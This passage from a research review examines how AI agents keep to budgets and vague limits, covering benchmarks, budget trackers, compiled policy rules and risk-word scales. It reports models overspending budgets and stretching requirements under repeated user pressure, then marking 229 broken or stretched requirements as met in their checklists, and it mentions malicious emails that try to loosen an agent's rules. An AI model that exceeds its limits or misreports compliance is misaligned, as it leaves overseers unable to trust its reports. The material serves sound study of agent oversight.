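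where $l$ and $h$ are the ends of the predicted range and $R$ is the amount the agent went on to use. The first factor is 1 if the range contains $R$ and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent needed 8 more units, a forecast of 6 to 10 would score 0.5 and a forecast of 2 to 4 would score nothing. A forecast of 0 to 20 would also score nothing, because it is too wide to be useful.

In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. Their predicted ranges contained the true figure about half the time at best (Gemini 3.1 Pro in the warehouse) and never at worst (Qwen3 235B on searches). Skill at a task correlated only weakly with skill at forecasting its cost (about 0.35). On runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget.

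Simple arithmetic often predicted spending in the warehouse as accurately as the models did. For example, if an agent has spent 400 dollars in the first 4 of 12 turns, a straight-line projection would be another 800 dollars over the remaining 8. The models predicted their storage needs more accurately than such projections did.

These are errors of forecasting, not of counting or reading, because the researchers gave the models the amount used so far. An agent that wrongly expects to finish soon may use up its budget with the job half done, when crossing the limit once more would achieve the most. Better forecasts could help it stop earlier or ask for more budget earlier. Lin and colleagues found that stopping whenever a model declared its task impossible saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens on failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

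### Limits with prices

A spending limit is harder to track than a count because each action has its own price. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) has 304 tasks, each with a stated budget and a price for every action. Searching local documents by keyword costs 18 units, reading a document costs 22, a web search costs 70, and a deep-research tool costs 260. Some tasks need only a cheap search, but others require the expensive tool. Strict success requires a correct answer, supporting evidence and no overspending.

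When three models used the priced tools directly, Claude Sonnet succeeded on 24.0 per cent of the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17.4 per cent and GPT-5.4 on 3.9 per cent. On the 72 questions that a cheap search could answer, Sonnet overspent 74 per cent of the time and Gemini 99 per cent. The margin was narrow. On one of these questions, which had a budget of 90, a scripted agent that tried cheap sources first spent 82, while a web search and one document would have cost 92.

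The researchers then varied the budget for the same 72 questions. The table shows the average amount that each model spent.

| Model | Budget of 90 | Budget of 240 | Budget of 480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34 | 62 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet | 122 | 161 | 191 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 116 | 191 | 248 |

All three models spent more when given larger budgets, even though a budget of 90 was already enough. With the largest budget, Gemini bought the deep-research tool for 19 per cent of the questions. GPT-5.4 spent little on these questions, but it often answered without looking for evidence and got only about a quarter right in the main test. It also rarely used the deep-research tool when it needed to. On 115 questions that required deep research, which cost about 322 units in all, it never used the tool with a budget of 202, and used it once with 370 and three times with 644.

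GPT-5.4's results show why staying under a budget is weak evidence that an agent uses the budget to make decisions. For example, a robot that never leaves its charger would also comply with "at most twice". Gemini's overspending is also hard to attribute to random slips, which would sometimes make an agent stop too early. Gemini may have consistently missed costs or given the budget little weight. Wu and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which answered more questions correctly. But in that part of the study they estimated effort afterwards from running time and file changes, so the results don't show whether these newer models keep to prices.

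### Limits that erode over a conversation

Agents often receive further requests after being given a limit. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, studied whether models still follow limits when a user keeps asking for improvements. Seven models wrote research proposals from 38 briefs, each with five to eight firm requirements. In the main condition, the user asked over several turns for changes such as a more novel idea or an extra component. Kruthof compared the results with proposals written in a single turn, and scored 2,116 runs in all.

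After each of the first five turns, the model had to restate the brief in a separate copy of the conversation, so that doing so would not influence the real one. The models restated the requirements almost perfectly, yet many of their final proposals no longer met them. The share of runs with both a correct restatement and a non-compliant proposal ranged from 7.9 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 93.4 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B.

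Those figures come from Claude Opus 4.6 and depend heavily on the scorer. When GPT-5.4 scored the same proposals, the range was 42.1 to 98.7 per cent. By Opus's scoring, about nine in ten of the non-compliant proposals stretched a requirement without clearly breaking it. Human raters, who give a firmer estimate of serious failures, found at least one outright violation in 7.7 per cent of the proposals written in one go and in 36.6 per cent of those written under pressure.

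The brief stayed in the text and the models could repeat it, so forgetting can't explain the change. Some of it may be a reasonable response to the user, who asked for more, but GPT-5.4 received the same requests and had the lowest rate by both scorers. The models also usually didn't point out a conflict. In the runs of five commercial models, the models' closing checklists included 229 requirements that a proposal had stretched or broken. The models marked 223 of them as met and flagged none as a problem.

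A serious difficulty with leaving limits in words is that the flexibility that lets an agent make a sensible exception also lets it stretch a limit a little each time someone gives it a reason. Proposals failed to meet 19.8 per cent of the resource limits in the briefs, the highest rate for any type of requirement, compared with 2.5 per cent of prohibitions. A robot that keeps hearing "make it cleaner" could interpret "only rarely" more and more generously, and report at the end of the shift that it had complied.

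A limit on crossings is easier to check than a limit on a written plan, because anyone can count crossings. Kruthof's models only wrote proposals, so their rates may not carry over to agents that act. A model can also repeat a limit correctly without understanding it. For example, a robot could recite "at most twice" but take it to mean two round trips.

Reminders helped only some models. Kruthof had the models go over the brief again after the second and fourth turns, and the non-compliant share fell from 55.4 to 36.0 per cent for Qwen3-235B, but only from 93.4 to 92.1 per cent for Llama.

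### Showing the agent what is left

If agents lose count, a program can count for them. Liu and colleagues built one called Budget Tracker, which adds a short note after each tool response with the number of calls used and remaining for each tool. It requires no extra training of the model, and at the start it also advises the model on how to search when the budget is large or small.

The researchers tested three models on three sets of hard search questions, with a limit of 100 calls per tool. Accuracy was higher with the tracker in all nine comparisons, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. On one set, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 12.6 per cent of the questions correctly without the tracker and 14.6 per cent with it.

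The tracker made more difference to efficiency. With a limit of 10 calls per tool and the tracker, Gemini answered 12.8 per cent correctly, about the same as with a limit of 100 and no tracker, but it made 40 per cent fewer searches and cost 31 per cent less. The tracker didn't reduce searches when the limit stayed the same. With 10 calls allowed, Gemini averaged 7.9 searches without the tracker and 8.5 with it.

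Part of the tracker's benefit comes from prompting the agent to use calls that would otherwise go unused. Without the tracker and with 100 searches allowed, Gemini used about 14 on average, often because it concluded that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck. The tracker's note ends with the instruction "Make the best use of the available resources." That suits a search agent, but an owner who says "at most twice" isn't asking the robot to cross twice. A tracker for the robot would need different wording, or it might encourage an unnecessary second crossing.

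In these experiments the software stopped the agent when any budget ran out, so they don't show whether the agent would have stopped by itself. The small model that Lamb and colleagues tested could also see its remaining budget, but before special training it often failed to stop by itself. Its limit was on tokens, which are harder to control than tool calls because a model can't know exactly how long its next answer will be.

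A tracker can therefore prevent miscounting, but it can't make an agent stop, and it could make a misreading of the limit harder to notice. A tracker that counts round trips when the owner meant single crossings would show "1 used, 1 remaining" after two crossings, and the agent would have no reason to doubt it.

Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, object that displaying the budget still relies on the model to regulate itself. In their method a program helps decide where the agent's effort goes. The model proposes several lines of search and gives each a value $V$ for how promising it looks. The program picks one at random, with a weight of

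$$w=V^{1/r},$$

where $r$ is the fraction of the budget that remains. With the full budget, a line valued at 0.8 is twice as likely to be chosen as one valued at 0.4. When a quarter remains, the exponent is 4 and the first line is 16 times as likely. The agent explores widely at first and concentrates on its best lead as the budget runs down, without having to work out for itself that it should.

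This method and the full tracker both need a total to count down from, and "only rarely" doesn't give one. CCTU, *EcoAgent-Bench* and the tracker experiments all used numerical limits, so they don't test the strongest part of the case for judgement, that an agent can apply a vague word sensibly in context. A simpler tracker could help with vague limits by showing a running record, such as "three crossings today, two of them to reach the charger". The robot would no longer have to count, but it would still have to decide whether a fourth crossing is consistent with "rarely".

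## The case for turning the words into rules that software enforces

Some engineers would rather interpret the owner's sentence once than have the robot reinterpret it before every crossing. Before the robot moves, a person or a language model translates "cross the wet floor at most twice a day" into a short rule, which the owner reads and corrects if necessary. An ordinary program outside the robot's control then checks each proposed crossing against the rule and blocks any that would break it.

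Turning the words into a stored rule makes translation errors easier to find. If a language model misreads "twice" when writing the rule, the mistake sits in one line that someone can read and test in advance. A model that judges each crossing separately can misread the limit on any of them, perhaps after hours of correct behaviour. A rule held in a separate program also stays the same however often users ask for improvements, whereas the models in Kruthof's experiments stretched their limits when users kept asking.

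Engineers can also withhold text that might mislead the translating model. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives that model only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, so a malicious email that the agent reads later can't loosen the rule unless the user asked the agent to follow instructions in that email.

Software is fast enough to check every action against the rules. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) compiled written policies into rules and checked each tool call against them in about 3 microseconds. When a language model checked the calls instead, simulated customer-service conversations took 74 per cent longer.

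### How a car assistant's harness compiles "open more than 20%"

*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) describes a harness built for a car's voice assistant. A harness is a program that surrounds a language model and checks the actions it proposes. The assistant has to follow a written policy. Under one clause, when it switches on the air conditioning, it must close every window that is "open more than 20%".

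A language model compiles the policy at the start of the first conversation, and the harness stores the result for reuse. The model first splits the policy into individual requirements. It gives each one a type, such as prohibition or automatic action, and names the commands that trigger it. The window clause becomes an automatic action that the air-conditioning command triggers. The model then tries to fill in five slots.

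| Slot | Value for the window clause |
|---|---|
| Reading to fetch | the positions of the car's windows |
| Field to compare | each window's position, in per cent |
| Comparison | > |
| Threshold | 20 |
| Obligation | close that window |

The harness checks the obligation against the car's real commands and the values they accept. If the obligation doesn't match them, the harness drops the executable version and keeps the requirement only as advice.

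Suppose the assistant proposes to switch on the air conditioning while the driver's window is 25 per cent open, the front passenger's is fully open, and the rear windows are at 0 and 10 per cent. The harness compares each position with 20 per cent and returns two commands for the assistant to add, one to close each front window. It uses the positions the windows would have after the proposed actions, so if the assistant proposed to open all the windows halfway and switch on the air conditioning together, the harness would require it to close them all.

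Anyone who reads the five slots can see whether "more than" became > or ≥, which decides what happens to a window at exactly 20 per cent. But the form has no slot for a running count or a period of time, so "at most twice a day" doesn't fit it directly. The robot would need a tool that reports the number of crossings so far today, which the rule could compare with 2. The tool's author would have to decide what counts as a crossing and when the day begins.

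The harness also corrects drafts more reliably than it blocks them. The assistant gets a fixed number of attempts to repair a draft, then makes one last revision, which the published algorithm releases without checking it. A program meant to prevent crossings of a wet floor should block the crossing instead.

### Counts and periods in four other systems

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a rule language built around the order of events. A typical rule requires an agent to confirm a customer's identity before it looks up an order. The five basic predicates are Before, After, Seq (one call and later another), Forall and Exists, and none of them counts events or uses clock time. Rules can refer to data that a tool stores, so here too a tool could keep the count and a rule could check it.

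Yu and colleagues rely on 34 conditions that a person programmed in advance for three areas of customer service. The compiler matches each clause of a policy to a condition and to the tools the condition should guard. An airline's limit of "at most three gift cards" per reservation became a rule that blocks a booking when the condition "payment limits violated" holds. The rule format has no slot for a number, so the limit of three must be in the code a person wrote for the condition. The language model therefore can't change the number, but it also can't translate a limit unless someone has written a condition for it.

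The gift-card limit covers one booking, so the program can check it from a single tool call. The customer's "yes" is the closest thing to a running budget in Yu and colleagues' system. Each "yes" permits one change to the database, and the program uses it up even if the change fails.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write rules in Datalog, a language for drawing conclusions from recorded facts. A Datalog rule for "at most twice a day" could look like this:

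```
Deny(a) :- Crossing(a), Crossing(b), Crossing(c),
           EarlierSameDay(b, a), EarlierSameDay(c, a), b != c.
```

The program blocks crossing *a* if it finds two different crossings, *b* and *c*, earlier on the same day. A limit of 50 written this way would need 50 earlier events and 1,225 conditions to ensure they are all different. Many versions of Datalog add a function for counting, which avoids the problem. Time is still awkward to handle because, as Palumbo and colleagues note, their language has no built-in notion of it, so whoever writes a rate limit has to track timestamps by hand.

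Tiffany and colleagues generate a new policy for each task. The policy is a regular expression, which is a pattern that describes the permitted sequences of tool calls. With *c* for a crossing, 1 for doing nothing, + for "or" and a dot for "then", "at most twice" becomes

$$(c+1)\cdot(c+1).$$

The robot may match this pattern by crossing twice, once or not at all, and another operator allows other actions in between. Short Python functions can check the details of a call against earlier calls, so they should be able to add up prices. But a policy lasts for only one task. If a shopping agent gets five tasks in a week and starts each with a fresh $50, it can spend $250. A weekly limit needs a total that carries over between tasks.

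The systems also differ in how they check the translation.

| System | How it can count | Period | Check on the translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchekir and colleagues | a tool reports the count | whatever the tool uses | a program checks that commands and values exist |
| Kamath and colleagues | a tool reports the count | whatever the tool uses | one test against hand-written rules |
| Yu and colleagues | code for a prepared condition | mostly one tool call | majority vote over five translations, automatic checks, replay of old conversations |
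| Palumbo and colleagues | distinct events in a rule | timestamps kept by hand | a comparison of rules with the original clauses |
| Tiffany and colleagues | repetition in the pattern, or Python | one task | the translating model reviews its own draft |

### A counter for "at most twice a day"

In an ordinary programming language the limit takes about a dozen lines.

```
limit = 2
used  = 0
day   = today()

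when the robot asks to cross:
    lock the counter
    if today() is not day:
        day  = today()
        used = 0
    if used + 1 > limit:
        unlock the counter
        refuse, and give the reason
    else:
        used = used + 1
        unlock the counter
        allow the crossing
```

The lock prevents two requests from reading the same value of `used`. The program adds 1 before the robot moves, so an attempt that fails halfway still counts. It must also save `used` and `day` to permanent storage, or restarting the robot would restore the full budget.

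This budget resets at midnight, so a robot could cross at 23:40, 23:50, 00:05 and 00:15 without breaking the rule. If the owner meant any period of 24 hours, the program has to store the time of each crossing, discard times more than 24 hours old, and refuse a request if two times remain. The 00:05 crossing would then have to wait until 23:40 that evening.

### Why temporal logic struggles with "rarely"

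Engineers who want to prove that a program obeys its rules often write the rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". It can express "at most twice" for a whole run by forbidding any crossing that is followed by a second and then a third. But the plain version doesn't measure elapsed time, so it can't express "within 24 hours".

Metric temporal logic adds time limits to the operators, but the obvious formula is still wrong. Suppose it forbids a third crossing that comes within 24 hours of the second, if the second came within 24 hours of the first. Crossings at hours 0, 20 and 40 would break this rule, even though no 24-hour period contains all three. The formula limits each gap separately, but the owner's limit applies to their total.

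"Only rarely" may also mean a rate, such as one crossing for every twenty trips on dry floor. If $D$ is the number of dry trips so far and $C$ the number of crossings, the limit is

$$20\,C\le D .$$

The robot is allowed 10 crossings after 200 dry trips and 100 after 2,000. No formula in plain temporal logic can express this limit, because each such formula is equivalent to a machine with a fixed number of memory states. If the machine is run on 20 dry trips, then 40, then 60 and so on, two of these histories must eventually leave it in the same state. It must then allow the same number of further crossings after both, although the limit allows more after the longer one.

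Plain temporal logic can in principle express a rate over a fixed number of recent trips, because tracking it needs only finite memory. But a formula that listed every permitted pattern for "at most 5 crossings in the last 100 trips" would contain about 79 million of them, while a language that can count can express the limit in one line. For spending limits, the language must also be able to add, because purchases have different prices.

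### Holding a spending limit

The robot's program has a preset cost of 1 for each crossing. But the price of an action is often uncertain beforehand, for example when an agent pays for a language model's answer by length. A program that checks the total only after each payment detects an overrun only once the money is spent. With $49 of a $50 budget spent, it would still allow a purchase of any size.

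A safer program reserves an estimate first. It allows an action only if

$$\text{spent}+\text{reserved}+\text{estimate}\le\text{budget},$$

where "reserved" is the sum of the estimates for actions still in progress. When the bill arrives, the program removes the reservation and adds the real price to the amount spent. The total can't exceed the budget as long as no bill exceeds its estimate. Cautious estimates have a cost too. With $46 spent, a purchase with an estimate of $5 would fail the check even if its real price turned out to be $3.

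Several agents that share a budget can overspend even if each one checks first. Two agents may both read that $40 has been spent, both conclude that an $8 purchase fits, and together bring the total to $56. Khan's counter, which admitted one agent at a time, prevented this fault in all 30 test runs. The design is a better reason for confidence than the test results, because no agent can read the total while another is updating it. The 30 runs alone are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10 per cent.

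Dividing the budget removes the need for a shared counter. Five agents with $10 each can't spend more than $50 between them. However, an agent that needs $12 has to stop even if the other four have spent nothing. As a compromise, agents can draw small allowances from a common pool and return what they don't use.

Negative amounts can defeat all of these checks. If an agent records a purchase of −$100, the total passes the check and the agent can then spend an extra $100. It might do this innocently by entering a refund it expects. The program should reject purchases with negative prices and credit a refund only when the shop's records confirm it.

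A counter also works only if every route to the action passes through it. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee depends on their program intercepting every relevant action before it takes effect, and on accurate records of earlier events. If the robot has both a command for crossing the floor and a general command for driving to any point, it can use the general command to cross without triggering a rule on the crossing command. Tiffany and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with tools that run arbitrary Python code, since it is much harder for a program to predict what code will do than to check the amount of a payment.

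### How accurate the translations are

High scores for enforcement don't show that the rules match the policy. Kamath and colleagues' agents complied with the policy in every run, but the researchers had written the rules themselves. In their one test of translating a policy into rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rules for a retail policy. A small agent did as well under these rules as under the hand-written ones, with full compliance and 42.11 per cent of tasks completed, though Claude's rules contained some unnecessary checks. The test covered only one policy, and it gives no evidence about counting because the rule language has no counting operator.

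Two other results reflect enforcement and the agent's own ability as well as translation, so neither shows how many clauses the compiler translated correctly. Three frontier models completed 81.5 per cent of airline tasks under Palumbo and colleagues' rules, up from 74.7 per cent without them. Bouchekir and colleagues' assistant completed 53.3 per cent of its tasks in all three attempts, compared with 50.0 per cent for the competition organisers' baseline.

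The most useful comparison comes from Yu and colleagues, who took recorded conversations in which nothing enforced the policy and checked which tool calls their compiled rules and a separate set of hand-written rules would have blocked.

| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that the hand-written rules block | 234 | 190 |
| Share of these that the compiled rules also block | 97.4% | 80.5% |
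| Calls that the compiled rules block | 228 | 159 |
| Share of these that the hand-written rules also block | 100% | 96.2% |

The compiled rules rarely blocked anything that the hand-written ones allowed, but on the retail policy they missed about a fifth of what they should have caught. Yu and colleagues report a similar pattern for AgentSpec, an earlier system. When a language model wrote AgentSpec's rules for embodied agents such as robots, about 96 per cent of their flags were correct, but they caught only 71 per cent of what they should have.

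In live tests, the compiled rules cut the share of database changes that broke the policy from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent for the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent for the retailer. Just over half of the remaining retail violations involved two clauses that the compiler had not turned into rules.

A missing rule is worse than a slightly wrong number because it leaves no limit to enforce. An owner who compiles one sentence will probably notice if no rule comes out, but a missing rule is much easier to overlook in a policy with hundreds of lines.

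Tiffany and colleagues found that some policies were too loose and others too strict. They assumed that an attacker had taken full control of the agent, and looked for attacks that the policy would still permit. Needlessly loose policies accounted for 1.8 per cent of these attacks on a set of short tasks and 16 per cent on a set of longer ones. One policy specified which payment the agent could edit but not the new recipient. Another blocked legitimate work because it required "London Luxury Hotel" where the database had "London Luxury".

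None of these studies reports accuracy separately for clauses that contain a number. The evidence supports compiled rules in general, but it doesn't show how often a compiler would turn "at most twice" into the wrong budget.

### When the rule itself is wrong

The main objection to compiled rules is that a program enforces a misreading as strictly as a correct reading. If the compiler takes "twice" to mean two round trips, the counter will allow four crossings every day and the log will show no violations. An agent using its own judgement might ask before making the third crossing.

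While developing their compiler, Yu and colleagues used it on a telecoms policy that required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiler instead produced a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time the agent should send them.

Static checks, which examine a rule without running it, can catch some errors. One retail policy required the agent to identify the customer before doing anything else. The compiler produced a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was identified, including the two tools that identify customers, so no conversation could proceed. A simple program found the fault by comparing the blocked tools with those that could lift the block. Such checks repaired or rejected 36.7 per cent of the candidate rules for the airline and 13.2 per cent for the retailer. When the researchers switched off the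 checks in a separate test, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

The telecoms rule about overdue bills passed every static check even though it did the reverse of what was intended. A budget set to 4 instead of 2 would pass too. The researchers caught the reversed rule by replaying old conversations, in which it would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests that agents made in successful runs. Replay is good at exposing rules that are too strict, but it wouldn't flag a budget that is too high, because such a budget blocks too little.

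Another answer is to generate tests. Yu and colleagues describe a system by Zwerdling and colleagues in which a language model writes examples of permitted and forbidden behaviour, and the compiler rewrites its code until it handles them all correctly. A test at the third crossing would catch a program that used the wrong comparison sign. It might not catch a misreading that the compiler and the test writer share. If both take "twice" to mean two round trips, the test will allow a fourth crossing.

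That leaves human review. Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every requirement in the original text has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the text. This takes a minute for a single limit, and an owner who sees a budget of 4 will probably ask why. But people misread policies too. In Yu and colleagues' tests, one airline clause prohibits changes to basic economy flights, while another lets the same customers change cabin. Both the compiled rule and the hand-written rule wrongly blocked cabin changes, so comparing the two sets of rules could not reveal the mistake. The researchers found it when they had another model review individual refusals and then checked the records themselves.

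Sometimes the text supports two readings. The airline's agent must get a "yes" from the customer before it changes a booking, but one "yes" might cover a single change or a whole list of changes that the agent has just read out. If each change needs its own "yes", 66.3 per cent of the unrestricted agent's changes broke the policy, compared with 36.8 per cent if one "yes" can cover a list. Both readings produce rules that work, so no static check can choose between them, and someone with authority over the policy has to decide.

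Reviewers are more likely to notice such questions if they see examples alongside the rule. An owner may approve "2 crossings per calendar day" without thinking about round trips. A sample day on which the robot crosses the floor, comes back, and is refused a third crossing would bring them to the owner's attention.

Reviewing a rule compiled from "only rarely" takes more than checking for errors. Tiffany and colleagues' system produces a broad policy when a request is vague, and they suggest that a future version could ask the user to clarify it first. A compiler that sets the limit at 2 without asking is guessing, and the original order contains no number to compare with the guess. The owner therefore has to decide how many crossings are acceptable, perhaps for the first time.

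## The case for making people state the number

An owner who says "only rarely" may never have settled on a number of crossings. If so, there is no number for a trained model to infer or a compiler to extract, and someone else ends up choosing the budget the robot enforces. On this view, the owner should choose the number before the robot moves. Stating it also avoids later arguments about what "rarely" meant. If the owner typed "2" and the robot crossed three times, it exceeded the limit.

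Under the mildest version of this requirement, owners can still state limits in words, but only words from a published dictionary that gives each one a number.

### Official dictionaries for "rare" and "unlikely"

A 2009 guideline from the European Commission gives drug companies five words for the frequency of side effects.

| Word | Share of patients affected |
|---|---|
| Very common | 1 in 10 or more |
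| Common | from 1 in 100 to just under 1 in 10 |
| Uncommon | from 1 in 1,000 to just under 1 in 100 |
| Rare | from 1 in 10,000 to just under 1 in 1,000 |
| Very rare | fewer than 1 in 10,000 |

Under the guideline, companies should also avoid general reassurances such as "adverse reactions are normally rare". If sources put a side effect in different bands, the company should normally choose the band with the highest frequency.

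The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has a similar scale for probabilities. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets it out as follows.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
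| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

These terms overlap, so an outcome with a 95 per cent probability is both "likely" and "very likely". When the evidence is good enough, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer authors to give a range such as 90–95 per cent instead of a term.

Neither table would work as is for the cleaning robot. If "rarely" meant fewer than 1 trip in 1,000, a robot that makes 20 trips a day would have to average less than one wet crossing every 50 days. Most owners probably mean something much looser. A household dictionary would need its own numbers and would have to specify whether they apply per trip, per room or per day.

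### How closely readers follow the dictionaries

*Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) combined ten randomised trials, led by Berry and Knapp, of the European words for how often a drug causes side effects. Participants read a short leaflet that gave the frequency of a medicine's side effect in either words or numbers, and most then estimated the chance of having it. Those who read the words gave much higher estimates.

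| Word | Average gap between word readers and number readers |
|---|---|
| Very common | 32 percentage points |
| Common | 35 percentage points |
| Uncommon | 11 percentage points |
| Rare | 10 percentage points |

The gap for "rare" is the most serious in relative terms, because the word officially means less than 0.1 per cent.

Numbers didn't produce accurate estimates either. In the trials that reported it, only 9 to 50 per cent of the people who had read a number gave the correct probability. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises one trial of 120 patients taking statins. Patients whose leaflet called a side effect "rare" estimated its chance at 18.0 per cent on average. Those who saw the figure, 0.04 per cent, estimated 2.1 per cent, much closer but still about 50 times too high. Some of them may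 have believed that their own risk was above average, so their answers don't necessarily show that they misread the figure.

Replacing one vague word with another doesn't seem to help. In a survey of 1,003 adults in England, 81.2 per cent thought a "common" mild side effect would affect more than 1 person in 10, when the official definition is fewer. "Likely", "high chance" and similar phrases produced nearly the same results. People seemed to sort all the phrases into likely and unlikely, and mostly ignored finer distinctions.

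Climate reports have the same problem. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) describes a study in which 223 volunteers read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and gave their best, lowest and highest estimates of the probabilities its writers had in mind. One group could open the official table defining the probability terms at any time, yet only 13.5 per cent of its ranges fell wholly within the official ones, compared with 6.1 per cent in a group without the table.

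Some of the errors may have come from double negatives in several of the sentences, such as a statement that it is "unlikely" that storms "will not become more intense". But a quarter of the volunteers put "very likely" below 70 per cent, even though the sentences with that phrase had no double negatives.

### Printing the number beside the word

Two further groups in the experiment by Budescu and colleagues saw a range of numbers beside each term. This cut the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53 to 41 per cent. For "very unlikely", which officially means less than 10 per cent, the median estimate fell from 33 to 17 per cent. Verma, Howgego and Padma report for SciDev.Net that in a later study covering 24 countries, only 40 per cent of people matched the official definitions even when they saw the figures. Budescu told SciDev.Net that some people's own views about the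 climate may have influenced their answers.

Putting numbers beside the words helped, but the drug trials suggest that numbers alone work better. Knapp and colleagues tested leaflets for a cancer medicine with 339 people. Some leaflets gave only a number, and others added the official word. Adding the word raised people's estimates for every side effect the researchers asked about, four of them significantly. In the University of York's *Judging the risk of medicine* (2015), Knapp cautions that this was a single study of one medicine with participants recruited online.

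Webster, Weinman and Rubin (2017), who studied how leaflets shape patients' expectations of side effects, used the combined format in the English survey. When told that a side effect was "common" and might affect up to 1 in 10 people, 45 per cent thought it likely or very likely to happen to them. The official bodies still use the words alongside the numbers. A draft leaflet template from the European Medicines Agency recommends phrases such as "Rare: may affect up to 1 in 1,000 people". It advises against giving both ends of a range, because readers in tests did not understand them well. This advice matters less for a worded limit, which needs only an upper end.

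These results suggest that the robot's confirmation screen should read "at most 2 crossings a day" rather than "rarely (at most 2 crossings a day)". The second version makes it easy for the owner to approve the word "rarely" without considering the number.

### Speakers don't follow the dictionaries either

In most of these experiments, people read a word and supplied a number. A robot's owner does the opposite, starting with a rough idea of how many crossings are acceptable and then choosing a word for it. Participants in *Risk communication in clinical trials* also went from number to word, choosing one of the five European words to describe a frequency they were shown.

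For 1 in 200, officially "uncommon", 29 per cent chose that word and 45 per cent chose "common". For 1 in 4,000, officially "rare", 24 per cent chose "rare" and 34 per cent chose "uncommon". A program that looked up the speaker's word could set a limit that is far too loose. If someone means 1 in 200 but says "common", the table allows anything up to 1 in 10, which is twenty times as much. Even the right word can produce a loose limit, because each of the middle bands covers a tenfold range. Someone who means 1 in 4,000 and says "rare" gets a ceiling of 1 in 1,000.

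These errors run in the opposite direction from the ones readers make. People who take "common" to mean about 34 per cent should not use it for 0.5 per cent, yet nearly half of the participants did. They may have spread the five words across the frequencies in front of them instead of considering what each word normally means. Whatever the reason, a dictionary based on how people read these words could be wrong about what people mean when they use them.

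Software has less trouble following a table, because it can look up each word exactly. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) describes training language models to choose words such as "likely" according to a fixed table of confidence levels. But the owner hasn't read the table. The robot can fix this by showing the owner the number it looked up, but then it is asking the owner what number they meant, and the table only supplies a suggested answer.

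### When a question is worth asking

A question costs the owner some attention and may delay the job. It is worth asking when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than that cost. Let $B$ be the budget that the owner wants, $b$ the budget that the robot enforces, $L(b,B)$ the loss when the two differ, and $c$ the cost of the interruption. If the owner's answer is always right, the robot should ask when

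$$\min_b \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(b,B)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_b L(b,B)\Bigr]>c .$$

The first term is the expected loss from the robot's best guess. The second is the expected loss once it has the answer, which is zero if the right budget causes no loss.

Suppose the ambiguous "twice" is equally likely to mean two crossings or four, and the robot would use its whole budget either way. Each unwanted crossing loses the owner 3 points, and each useful crossing the robot wrongly skips loses 1. A budget of 2 loses 2 points if the owner meant four, for an expected loss of 1. A budget of 4 loses 6 points if the owner meant two, for an expected loss of 3. The best guess is therefore 2, and asking the owner is worthwhile if the question itself loses them less than 1 point.

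The case for asking is much stronger when an order will stay in force. Over 30 shifts, the expected loss from guessing 2 rises to 30 points, while the owner still only has to answer once.

The value of asking also depends on how reliable the answer is. If the owner answers correctly 90 per cent of the time, the expected loss after asking is 0.4 points, so the question is worth 0.6 points instead of 1. If a careless owner is right only 75 per cent of the time, the question is worth nothing, even though the wording is ambiguous. An answer of "four" would be wrong often enough that the robot would do just as well to keep to 2, and an answer of "two" wouldn't change its plan.

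The robot can wait to ask the owner until it is about to make a third crossing, because both readings of "twice" allow the first two. If only one shift in five gets that far, the robot interrupts the owner a fifth as often as it would by asking at the start. The drawback is that the owner may be asleep or out, and the robot then has to stay where it is until someone answers.

An agent also has to notice that a number is missing. Language models may not reliably raise such problems unprompted, since those in Kruthof's experiments flagged none of the 229 requirements they had stretched or broken. Software can do part of this job by refusing to run a rule with a missing number until the owner supplies it. But if a language model fills in the form, it may enter a plausible number, such as 2, that the owner never gave. The form should therefore record which of the owner's words each number came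 from, so that the program can ask the owner about any number without a source.

The wording of the question can influence the answer. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts' estimates can stay too close to earlier values, and an owner who reads "Is two a day all right?" may agree to two when they would have said one if left to choose. "How many times a day may I cross?" avoids suggesting a number, but it is harder to answer for an owner who has never thought about it. As a compromise, the robot could follow Budescu and colleagues' format and ask for the lowest and highest limits the owner would consider reasonable, as well as the best one. Unlike a single number, a wide range would show that the owner is unsure.

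### Signed caps on spending

Requiring a number is easier for spending, because people already think of it in dollars. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, has users authorise an agent's purchases by signing digital documents called mandates. If the user will be present for the purchase, they sign a cart that lists the exact items and the total price. If the agent will buy something in their absence, they sign a mandate in advance that describes the purchase in ordinary language and can set a maximum price and an expiry time.

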